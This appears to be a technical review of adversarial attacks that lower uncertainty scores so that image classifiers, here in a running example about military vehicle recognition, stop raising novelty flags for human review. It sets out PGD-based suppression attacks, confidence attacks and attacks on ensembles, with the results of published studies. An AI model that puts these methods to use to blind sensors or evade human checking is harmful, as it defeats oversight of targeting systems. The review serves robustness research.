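# Adversarial attacks that suppress uncertainty on unfamiliar or disguised military targets

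## What a novelty flag does and how it can be silenced

Automatic target recognition software names military objects, usually vehicles, in images from cameras, radar and other sensors. It typically contains a neural network trained on labelled images, which can only return names from the list it learned. Engineers therefore often add an uncertainty score, a number that should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. When the score passes a threshold, the system raises a novelty flag, a signal that a human should look at the object or that the system should reject its own prediction. A suppression attack changes the input to lower the score, so that the system gives an unfamiliar vehicle, a disguised one or a decoy a familiar name without raising the flag.

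Most direct measurements of such attacks come from small public collections of images, either handwritten digits or thumbnail photographs of animals and cars. None of the results in this section comes from pictures of military vehicles. The vehicles and scores in the running example are invented.

### Five names and a sixth vehicle

Suppose a recogniser is trained on images of five vehicle types: a tank, a troop carrier, a tracked howitzer, a rocket launcher and a fuel truck. It is then shown an air-defence vehicle that has the same hull as the troop carrier but appeared in none of the training images.

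The network turns the picture into five raw scores z, one for each type, and a function called softmax turns those into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_5)]

The five probabilities sum to one whatever the picture contains, and none of them stands for "something else". Suppose the raw scores are 4 for the troop carrier, 1 for the howitzer, 0 for the tank and the rocket launcher, and −1 for the fuel truck. The output is then "troop carrier, 91%". Only the differences between raw scores affect this result, so subtracting 10 from all five still gives 91%, even though every type now has far less support. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point when it describes softmax probabilities as relative confidence and not true uncertainty.

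A network reduces each image to a list of internal measurements, which can be treated as a point in feature space. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), which is about matching photographs to the cameras that took them, points out that a classifier with a fixed list of classes divides this space into unbounded regions, one for each known class. A point can therefore lie very far from every training image and still fall inside a known class's region. Ordinary neural networks have this problem, but *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016) presents a classifier whose "known" region is always bounded.

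Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, showed the effect by rotating a handwritten "1" in steps and feeding each version to LeNet, a small network for reading digits. The network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, giving the wrong digit quite a high probability. They attributed this partly to the exponential in softmax, which inflates the probability of the leading class.

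### The accept-or-refer rule

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe the usual remedy as a pair of components: a predictor, which names the input, and a rejector, which decides whether to let that name through. With an uncertainty score u(x) for an image x and a threshold τ, the rule is short:

if u(x) ≤ τ, report the most probable type; otherwise, raise the flag.

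*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the same rule in reverse, accepting a label only if its confidence reaches the threshold and marking everything else "unknown". The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested the largest softmax probability as a starting point for later methods, but warned that it is misleading when read in isolation. With a threshold of 0.3, the air-defence vehicle's novelty score of 0.09 is too low to raise the flag, so the vehicle passes as a troop carrier even without an attack.

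If a better score gives the air-defence vehicle 0.6, the flag goes up and an analyst looks at the picture. An opponent who wants the vehicle to pass unflagged then has to lower the score to 0.3 or less.

The rejection rate is the share of inputs that the model declines to classify at a given confidence threshold. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), a stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but rejects more objects. If the recogniser flags 50 of every 1,000 familiar vehicles, analysts can probably keep up. At 300, they may stop checking the flags. Choosing the threshold is also difficult because, according to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), engineers can base it only on the classes they already know.

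An operator watching only the overall rejection rate would not notice a suppression attack, though. The attack reduces only the rejections of unfamiliar vehicles, which are presumably rare, so the overall rate would hardly change. Those rejections provide all of the protection, while rejections of familiar vehicles are a nuisance.

The source of the score also matters. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one design in which the rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, scoring each only by its similarity to the training data. In another, the rejector uses the predictor's own output, as the softmax score does. This second design is easy to add to an existing recogniser, but it probably also helps the attacker, who then has to fool only one network instead of two.

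### Two sources of doubt

A high score can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not reduce it. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fair coin, where the right forecast is 50% heads however many tosses one has watched. The recogniser faces this kind of uncertainty with a blurred, end-on view of a vehicle, in which a tank and a howitzer look the same. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The air-defence vehicle causes this second kind, and a few hundred labelled pictures of it would resolve the uncertainty.

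An input is in-distribution if it comes from the kind of data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A novelty flag should respond to OOD inputs, so it needs a score that tracks epistemic uncertainty. But *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* notes that many reject options mostly catch inputs that fall between two known classes, which does not help with a vehicle that belongs to no known class.

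Even a good epistemic score flags some unfamiliar objects less reliably than others. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) reports work by Vaze and colleagues showing that an unknown object is harder to reject the more visual features, such as colour and shape, it shares with the known classes. A hovercraft would be easy to reject, but an air-defence vehicle on a troop carrier's hull starts out close to the threshold, so an attacker needs a smaller change to suppress the flag.

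Four families of network supply most of the scores in this literature.

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. It averages their outputs to make a prediction and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks and found that random starting weights and a random order of training examples made them differ enough.

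A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each weight. Software draws several sets of weights from that distribution, runs the image through the network with each set, and uses the spread of the predictions as the score.

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, in one pass. Engineers read these parameters as the amount of evidence for each class. Sensoy and colleagues, one of whom worked at the US Army Research Lab, define uncertainty so that it equals one, meaning "I do not know", when there is no evidence for any class.

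A distance-aware network is a single network whose confidence should fall as an input moves away from the training data in feature space. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) gives this idea some mathematical support by deriving a link between its own measure of epistemic uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, which is a point's distance from a cloud of data relative to the cloud's spread.

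### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The air-defence vehicle that passes as a troop carrier is an unfamiliar vehicle accepted as a known type. Its real type is not on the list, so the only correct outcome is a flag. The opponent may not care which of the five names the system assigns, as long as the score drops below the threshold.

A tank disguised as a fuel truck is a different problem because both vehicles are on the network's list of known classes. Without the disguise, the network would label the tank correctly and give it a low novelty score. The opponent has to change the label while keeping the score low. A partial disguise that made the network rate tank and truck as similarly likely could raise the flag by itself.

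An opponent may also want a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, to be accepted as a real target. The decoy's builder has already copied the features that lead the software to label it "tank". The novelty score must also be low for the deception to work, but it may be low without any attack. If the decoy looks the same as a real tank at the sensor's resolution, no score computed from the image can tell them apart. A suppression attack only matters for decoys imperfect enough to trigger the flag.

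Finally, a crew can paint a vehicle so strangely, with bold stripes like those on some Russian trucks, that the software misses it or flags it. Neither outcome is evidence that anyone has suppressed a novelty flag, because neither requires low uncertainty. If the detection stage misses the vehicle, the recogniser computes no score at all. If the software flags it, a human has to look, and an opponent who hopes to overwhelm the analysts would want the uncertainty score to be high. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes an integrity violation, which makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants, from an availability breakdown, which disrupts other people's timely and reliable use of the system. Overwhelming the analysts is closer to an availability breakdown.

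### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The modification is called the adversarial perturbation. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the attacker submits x + δ. The attack budget, written ε or given as a radius, is the largest size allowed for δ.

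Defining "largest" requires a norm, which is a way of measuring size, and two are common. The L-infinity norm is the biggest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For an image of that size, an L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker move one number from 0 to 1, or shift every number by 0.018, which is less than five steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every number by eight steps at once, which gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

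Budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 are typical of current work, and *USAD* (2026), which proposes a detector for adversarial examples, tests across that range. Kopetzki and colleagues use radii from 0.1 to 4.0 on rescaled inputs, so their figures are not comparable with a budget such as 8/255 until converted. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the stated budget can alter the decision, though the decision may still be wrong.

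None of these budgets fits a painted vehicle, because painters can change the vehicle's own pixels as much as they like but can't change the sky behind it or the lighting.

A label attack tries to change the predicted class, regardless of the uncertainty score, while a suppression attack tries to lower the score itself. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes a suppression attack on a Bayesian network that classifies handwritten digits. The attack altered images from an unrelated collection, notMNIST, to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes.

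In the test nearest to military imagery, label attacks raised the uncertainty score, which could help defenders detect them. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested a classifier for landmines and unexploded ordnance. Its uncertainty score came from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass to approximate a Bayesian neural network with little computation. A clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222, which rose markedly when label attacks made the classifier get the image wrong.

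Other tests found the opposite. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong label attacks, at a budget of only 1/255, on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. On most of 16 public datasets, accuracy and uncertainty both fell, so the model was wrong more often and more confident. Kopetzki and colleagues got a result in between with evidential and related networks, which labeled an attacked picture of a frog a "deer" or a "bird" with about the same certainty as they had for the original, or more. The landmine result is encouraging, but a defender cannot count on it, because it comes from one classifier on a handful of images and its attacks did not try to keep the score down.

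Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An adaptive adversary knows which defence is in use and designs the attack to defeat it, which NIST classes as white-box.

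NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any normal user. That reasoning fits a commercial image service better than an army's recogniser, which an enemy normally cannot query. The crew of the air-defence vehicle would more likely start from a substitute model trained on public photographs. If someone had captured a working recogniser, the crew might have almost full access to the real model.

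### How researchers score a flag

Papers seldom report results at a fixed threshold. They mostly report areas under curves, which summarise performance across all thresholds. Suppose a test contains two unfamiliar vehicles, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a positive example gets a higher detection score than a negative one. Here the positives are the unfamiliar vehicles. In five of the six pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar vehicle, the unfamiliar one scores higher, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If an attack lowers the two unfamiliar vehicles' scores to 0.05 and 0.02, they score below the familiar vehicle in every pair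 and the AUROC is zero.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of unfamiliar vehicles that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are unfamiliar. If the threshold is lowered step by step on the same attacked scores, the system flags the three familiar vehicles first. The fourth vehicle flagged is unfamiliar, which makes precision 1/4, and the fifth is the other unfamiliar one, which makes it 2/5. This is the worst possible ranking, but precision at those points is still well above zero because the test included only three familiar vehicles that could be flagged by mistake.

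Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, turned this into a formula. Let π be the share of positives in the test. False alarms cannot outnumber the negatives, so at recall r the precision is at least πr / (1 − π + πr). The area under that lower limit is the smallest possible AUC-PR:

minimum AUC-PR = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

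The minimum is about 0.31 for an even mix and about 0.05 when one example in ten is positive. Random guessing scores π, so that baseline also changes with the mix. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives this baseline as 0.5 for a balanced test and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives.

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked networks trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles by altering unfamiliar images, in this case photographs of house numbers. For one network, which imitates an ensemble, the largest attack radius reduced AUROC from 87.0 to 0.1 on a scale of 100 and AUC-PR from 82.8 to 15.4. By Boyd's formula, 15.4 is the lowest possible AUC-PR when about 28% of inputs count as positive, so it does not indicate any remaining skill, and guessing would have scored about 28.

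Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling AUC-PR so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best 1, though they say this reduces the effect of the mix of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles without removing it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* shows that subtracting the random baseline, or dividing by it, does not make results from different mixes comparable. AUROC is safer for comparing one test with another. AUC-PR is closer to an analyst's daily experience, but only if the share of unfamiliar vehicles is about the same in the test as on the road, and a benchmark with an even mix almost certainly has a far larger share.

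## How an attack lowers an uncertainty score

An attacker who has a copy of the recogniser can treat its uncertainty score as a quantity to minimise. For a picture x, a score u and an attack budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise u(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars around δ mean its size in the chosen norm. The problem doesn't include the vehicle's true type, so the attack can succeed whichever type the system reports. The experiments described below used public image collections, not military imagery, and the worked examples are invented.

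*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) puts a plus or minus sign in front of u to cover two opposite attacks. An overconfidence attack, which is the same as a suppression attack, lowers the score. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that operators waste time on needless referrals or stop trusting the system. Ledda and colleagues class the first as a violation of integrity and the second as a threat to availability, much as NIST divides attacks in general. One of their examples is a tool that counts crowds for the police and reports a margin of error. If an attacker shrinks that margin, officers may trust an undercount made in bad light.

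### Projected gradient descent

A network's score is too complicated for an attacker to solve for the minimum directly, so the search goes in small steps. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the original picture and works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the score, which gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
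2. Subtract a small fixed amount α from every number with a positive gradient, and add α to every number with a negative one.
3. Wherever the total change to a number exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Keep every number between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.
4. Repeat from the new picture, keeping the version with the lowest score so far.

In symbols, with t counting the steps and Proj standing for the third instruction:

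x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) − α · sign(∇u(x(t))) ]

This version is for the L-infinity norm. Under the L2 norm, attackers usually move along the gradient itself and shrink the whole perturbation when it gets too long.

Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of size 0.002, with the change to each pixel capped at values from 1/255 to 8/255. Even at the largest cap, a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit after 16 steps, and the remaining steps can correct earlier changes. Some of the targeted networks give slightly different answers on each pass, so they averaged over 30 random passes at every step. The total is 4,500 passes per picture, which is slow, but one ordinary graphics card can easily handle it.

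Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, or a substitute model from which the result may transfer.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a recogniser is trained on only three types and takes greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 numbers. It gives the air-defence vehicle raw scores of 1.2 for the troop carrier, 1.0 for the howitzer and 0.8 for the tank. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The system accepts a name only if its probability is at least 0.9, so it flags the vehicle because the highest probability is only 0.40.

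The result depends on the troop carrier's lead over each rival, called its margin. The margins here are 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose that the gradient of each margin has an average absolute size of 0.05 per pixel, positive on some pixels and negative on others. The attacker brightens the positive pixels by 0.01 and darkens the negative ones by 0.01. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the margin on average, and 10,000 of them add 5. The margins become 5.2 and 5.4, so the troop carrier's probability is

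1 / (1 + e^−5.2 + e^−5.4) = 0.99

and the flag stays silent. A change of 0.01 is less than three brightness steps. The attacker could even have stopped about halfway, because a gain of 2.6 is enough to reach 0.9, and that takes a change of only 0.0052 per pixel.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels, the margin moves by about √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, and the top probability stays near 0.4. Sensor noise is therefore very unlikely to suppress the flag, and adding random noise to pictures is a poor way to test how the flag would perform under attack. The difference between an attack and noise increases with resolution, because the attack's effect grows with the number of pixels and the noise's effect only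 with its square root.

The example makes two simplifications that favour the attacker. First, it assumes that the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, which is the only way both margins can gain 5. If the signs matched at only half the pixels, changes to the other half would raise one margin and lower the other. Each margin would then gain about 2.5, and the top probability would reach only 0.89, just below the threshold. Second, the calculation treats the gradient as constant while the picture changes. In a real network the gradient varies, which is why PGD recomputes it at every step.

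### Choosing what to minimise

An attacker has to decide which quantity to give to PGD. One option is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2) + p(3) ln p(3)]

For three types, entropy runs from 0, when one type has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The example starts at 1.09. Minimising entropy works poorly near the maximum. The gradient of entropy with respect to the raw score z_k is −p(k) [ln p(k) + H], which is zero for every type when the probabilities are exactly equal, so PGD has no direction to follow. In the example, the gradients are −0.070 for the troop carrier, +0.009 for the howitzer and +0.061 for the tank. A step would raise the troop carrier's score and lower the tank's, but barely change the score of the howitzer, the closest rival.

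Ledda and colleagues' Stabilizing Attack instead maximises confidence in c, the class that already has the highest probability, by minimising −ln p(c). The gradients are now −0.60 for the troop carrier, +0.33 for the howitzer and +0.27 for the tank, so the attack pushes down hardest on the howitzer, the second most probable type. Entropy still falls once one type has nearly all the probability.

The attacker can also minimise the estimator's own score, which determines whether an input is flagged. For a deep ensemble or a Bayesian network, that score may be the variance of the predictions, and Ledda and colleagues call this version the Minimum Variance Attack. It can lower variance without making the predictions confident. If all five networks in an ensemble give three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, the variance is zero but the entropy is high. A check based only on variance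 would not flag the input, but one based on entropy would. Pushing every network towards the same class lowers both variance and entropy.

For some recognisers, two of these options are the same. If the score is one minus the largest softmax probability, minimising it is the same as maximising confidence in the leading class. DUQ, a distance-aware network, is similar. It stores a central point for each class and uses an image's distance from the nearest one as its uncertainty, so an attack that moves the image towards a central point changes the label and the score together. Evidential networks are different because their scores also depend on the total amount of evidence.

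Ledda and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The Stabilizing Attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the Minimum Variance Attack did, even though the latter targets variance directly. Neither attack reduced accuracy on these familiar images, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have detected either one.

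The test with unfamiliar images is closer to the air-defence vehicle's situation. It mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and perturbed the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, all the methods were reasonably good at rejecting unfamiliar images first. As the budget grew, the networks began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. At 8/255, the Stabilizing Attack made both the deep ensemble and a network given dropout only after training fail completely. A network trained with dropout from the start did better. DUQ's scores deteriorated quickly even at small budgets, but larger budgets did not ruin them completely, perhaps because it is hard to move an unfamiliar image very close to a class's central point.

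### Why the leading class is the cheapest target

Suppose the attacker wanted the three-type recogniser to call the air-defence vehicle a tank. The tank starts with the lowest score of the three types, so the attack has to close the gaps to the other two before it can push the tank's score above theirs. To reach a probability of 0.9, it must raise the tank's margins by 3.2, compared with 2.6 for the troop carrier. The required increase is only about a quarter larger because the network was already close to undecided.

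The difference is much larger when one type is well ahead. In the earlier five-type example, the troop carrier had a raw score of 4 and the fuel truck −1. Raising the troop carrier from 91% to 99% takes a gain of 2.2 over every rival, but raising the fuel truck to 99% takes a gain of 9.7. If margins respond to the pixels at about the same rate in both cases, the fuel truck attack requires more than four times the budget.

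An attack that aims at another class raises uncertainty before lowering it, because the picture has to cross the boundary where two types are equally likely and uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues aimed at the most likely wrong class, uncertainty rose until the label flipped, then fell as the new class became more likely. They note that an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner used this kind of target to get past a variance-based detector on CIFAR-10 with a 98% success rate, but needed large perturbations.

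If an air-defence vehicle isn't among the classes a network knows, an opponent can make the network confident in any of those classes. A crew disguising a tank as a fuel truck has to overcome the network's existing preference for the correct answer. A small change to the input might therefore be enough to hide that the air-defence vehicle is unfamiliar, but not enough to disguise the tank.

A similar pattern appeared in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel separately. Ledda and colleagues found that pushing all the pixels towards the most common label, usually "background", lowered uncertainty more than forcing a wrong label on a large region, but they illustrate this with only two pictures. If the same thing happened to a picture of a vehicle, the network would label the vehicle as background. The system would then miss the vehicle entirely, rather than detect it and fail to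 flag it as unfamiliar.

### Why confident regions exist far from the data

An attack can only find a confident version of an unfamiliar picture if one exists within the budget. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of network always has confident regions far from its training data. These networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, or its variant leaky ReLU. They include convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

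According to the theorem, multiplying almost any input x by a growing number β makes the softmax probability of some class approach 1. The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units output positive numbers and the same ones output zero, the network only multiplies and adds, so its raw scores have the form Vx + a, where V has one row per class and a is a list of constants. Because the network has finitely many units, these patterns of positive and zero outputs divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

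As β grows, the input travels outwards along a straight line. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. The line must therefore end up in a region that it never leaves. There, the lead of class k over class j is

β (V_k − V_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

As β increases, the first term grows in proportion and the second stays fixed. One class's score therefore rises further above the others, and softmax gives that class a probability close to 1.

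The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, because two classes with identical rows could stay tied however large β becomes. Hein and colleagues argue that identical rows are hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem says "almost any" input because it excludes the rare inputs for which two leading classes grow at exactly the same rate. Dividing all the raw scores by 10 does not help, because a larger β makes up for it. A threshold on softmax confidence can't catch these scaled-up inputs either.

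Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, behave differently. Each raw score in these networks is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Every bump fades to nearly zero far from all of the examples, so the raw scores become nearly equal, and so do the probabilities.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images. It also covers only one network at a time. Two members of an ensemble could each become certain of a different class, and their disagreement would then remain high.

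Their experiments with pixel values in the range of real images are therefore more relevant to an attacker. They trained networks on small public collections such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, made noise images from shuffled or random pixels, and used PGD to raise the networks' confidence. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, nearly ten times 8/255. Even networks trained to give equal probabilities on noise were highly confident on some images close to noise. The altered images had no structure resembling the training images, so PGD did not have to draw a digit or a frog to make the network confident. By the same logic, an altered image that a network confidently labels "troop carrier" need not look any more like one to an analyst.

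### Damaging confidence without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which leaves every predicted label unchanged. ACE shifts the image one step along the sign of the confidence gradient, to raise confidence if the network's label is wrong and to lower it if the label is right. If the step changes the label, ACE halves its size and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy therefore stays the same, but wrong answers move up the confidence ranking and right ones move down.

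The ACE attack was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Before the attack, EfficientNet, a standard image network, correctly labelled a photograph of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it was more confident in the wrong label than in the correct one. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet and could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, just over one brightness step, almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. EfficientNet's overall accuracy was still 77.7%.

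Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by averaging the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible acceptance rate. The results below are for attacks built on substitute models, with a budget of 0.005.

| Network and source of confidence | Average error before | Average error after | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, softmax | 6.9% | 18.5% | 77.7% |
| ResNet50, softmax | 7.0% | 43.7% | 76.0% |
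| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, ResNet50 substitutes | 6.4% | 27.9% | 77.6% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, other substitutes | 6.4% | 18.2% | 77.6% |
| VGG16, softmax | 8.1% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
| VGG16, Monte Carlo dropout | 8.6% | 18.9% | 73.3% |

The single ResNet50 suffered most, probably because the substitutes in that test were also ResNet50s.

These figures overstate what a suppression attack alone would do, because part of the damage comes from lowering confidence in correct answers. The images were also in-distribution, so the flag was catching ordinary mistakes, not unfamiliar objects. Galil and El-Yaniv say a weakness of ACE is that the attacker must know each image's true label, but this would not hinder the crew of an unlisted vehicle. Every name the recogniser can give the vehicle is wrong, so the crew would always aim to raise confidence.

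Galil and El-Yaniv's work also supports the case for targeting the leading class. They tested SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which images to reject. In a version built on VGG16 and trained on CIFAR-10, 0.67% of accepted predictions were wrong before the attack. Attacking the rejection output directly raised this to 7.72%, but attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%, even though SelectiveNet does not use that confidence to reject images. With Monte Carlo dropout, attacking the softmax confidence was clearly more harmful than attacking the uncertainty score directly when larger perturbations were allowed, and slightly less harmful when only small ones were. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that attacking softmax confidence affects the margin more directly.

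The two studies' findings on deep ensembles seem to conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient than smaller ones. Ledda and colleagues ranked them as the least robust method they tested. At 8/255, attacks cut an ensemble's variance to around one millionth, compared with around one ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. But Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network's softmax confidence, while Ledda and colleagues compared them mostly with dropout. An ensemble can be more robust than a single network and still less robust than dropout. The table weakly supports this reading. With substitutes of a different design from the target, the average error grew 2.9-fold for the ensemble and 2.2-fold for VGG16 with dropout, though the underlying networks also differed.

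### Label attacks that lower uncertainty by themselves

An attacker may not need to target the uncertainty score. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (December 2025), ordinary label attacks lowered the entropy of CLIP's predictions on most of the 16 datasets. CLIP compares an image with short sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and applies softmax to the similarities, so an operator can add a class by writing another sentence.

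The study ran three label attacks for 100 steps each and changed each pixel by at most 1/255, well under half the change in the worked example. The attacks were PGD aimed at the label, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack, which combines several methods. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.5% without an attack to 3.5% under PGD and 4.1% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. For AutoAttack, the study's tables give 0.5% in one place and 5.6% in another, but CLIP was almost always wrong by either figure. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 52% to 0.02% on makes of car and from 20% to zero on types of aircraft.

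The rise and fall in uncertainty that Ledda and colleagues observed may partly explain why label attacks raised uncertainty in the landmine classifier but lowered it in CLIP. Suppose a recogniser is choosing between two types, and the correct type's logit is higher by 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves both types near 50%, where uncertainty is close to its maximum. If the attack continues until the wrong type's logit is higher by 5, the network gives that type 99%, and its uncertainty is lower than it was for the clean image. The number of steps and the stopping rule could therefore determine whether a label attack triggers the uncertainty flag or suppresses it.

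All 16 datasets contained only images whose true class was among the sentences CLIP could choose from, so the finding applies more to the tank disguised as a fuel truck than to the air-defence vehicle. A crew that can change the image enough to move it well past the decision boundary might get a low uncertainty score without aiming for one.

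## Attacks on ensembles and distance-aware networks

Deep ensembles and distance-aware networks are meant to flag unfamiliar objects that an ordinary network would classify confidently. In experiments, attacks have lowered the uncertainty scores of both. Those experiments used digits, letters, ordinary photographs, medical scans and random noise, not military imagery. The vehicle examples below are invented.

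### Disagreement as a number

Suppose an ensemble has M networks, and network m gives type k the probability p_m(k). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take the plain average as the ensemble's prediction:

p̄(k) = [p_1(k) + … + p_M(k)] / M

The entropy of this average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. It is high if every network is unsure, but also if each network is sure of a different type. Subtracting the networks' own average entropy leaves only the part that comes from disagreement:

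I = H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)] / M

This difference is the mutual information, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty. The subtracted term represents aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) points out that the mutual information is zero whenever all members predict the same distribution.

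Three networks trained to recognise only two types, the troop carrier and the howitzer, might give the air-defence vehicle "troop carrier" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The networks' individual entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.448 = 0.245 nats.

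An attack then moves the three probabilities to 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93. The total entropy falls to 0.199 and the networks' average entropy to 0.196, leaving a mutual information of 0.003. Total entropy has dropped by about 70% and mutual information by about 99%.

Like variance, mutual information can fall without any network becoming confident. If the three networks gave probabilities of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, mutual information would be about 0.0005, although the total entropy would still be 0.693.

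Mutual information can be a poor novelty score even without an attack. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ensembles on photographs at ImageNet scale. On some unfamiliar datasets, mutual information gave a false-positive rate 30–40% higher than the entropy of a single network did, at a true-positive rate of 95%. They think ensembles detect novelty well because each member is an imperfect detector and averaging several gives a better one.

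### Why one perturbation moves every member

An ensemble may be hard to attack because a single picture has to mislead several networks at once. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an ensemble decides by majority vote and an attack fools each member independently, the chance of fooling the majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. With five members and a 20% chance of fooling each one, the attack fools three or more about 6% of the time.

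Assuming that the networks' errors are independent is reasonable when an attack is built against one network and then tried on very different ones. The assumption fails when the attacker has copies of all five networks in the ensemble, because the attacker then searches for an image that all five get wrong.

The members are also similar to one another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every network on the whole training set because using random resamples, each with only about 63% of the distinct examples, gave worse results. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) used gradients to identify the features behind each member's predictions and found that they varied little between members. In the running example, all the networks learned to recognise the troop carrier from the same photographs, probably relying heavily on its hull, which the air-defence vehicle shares.

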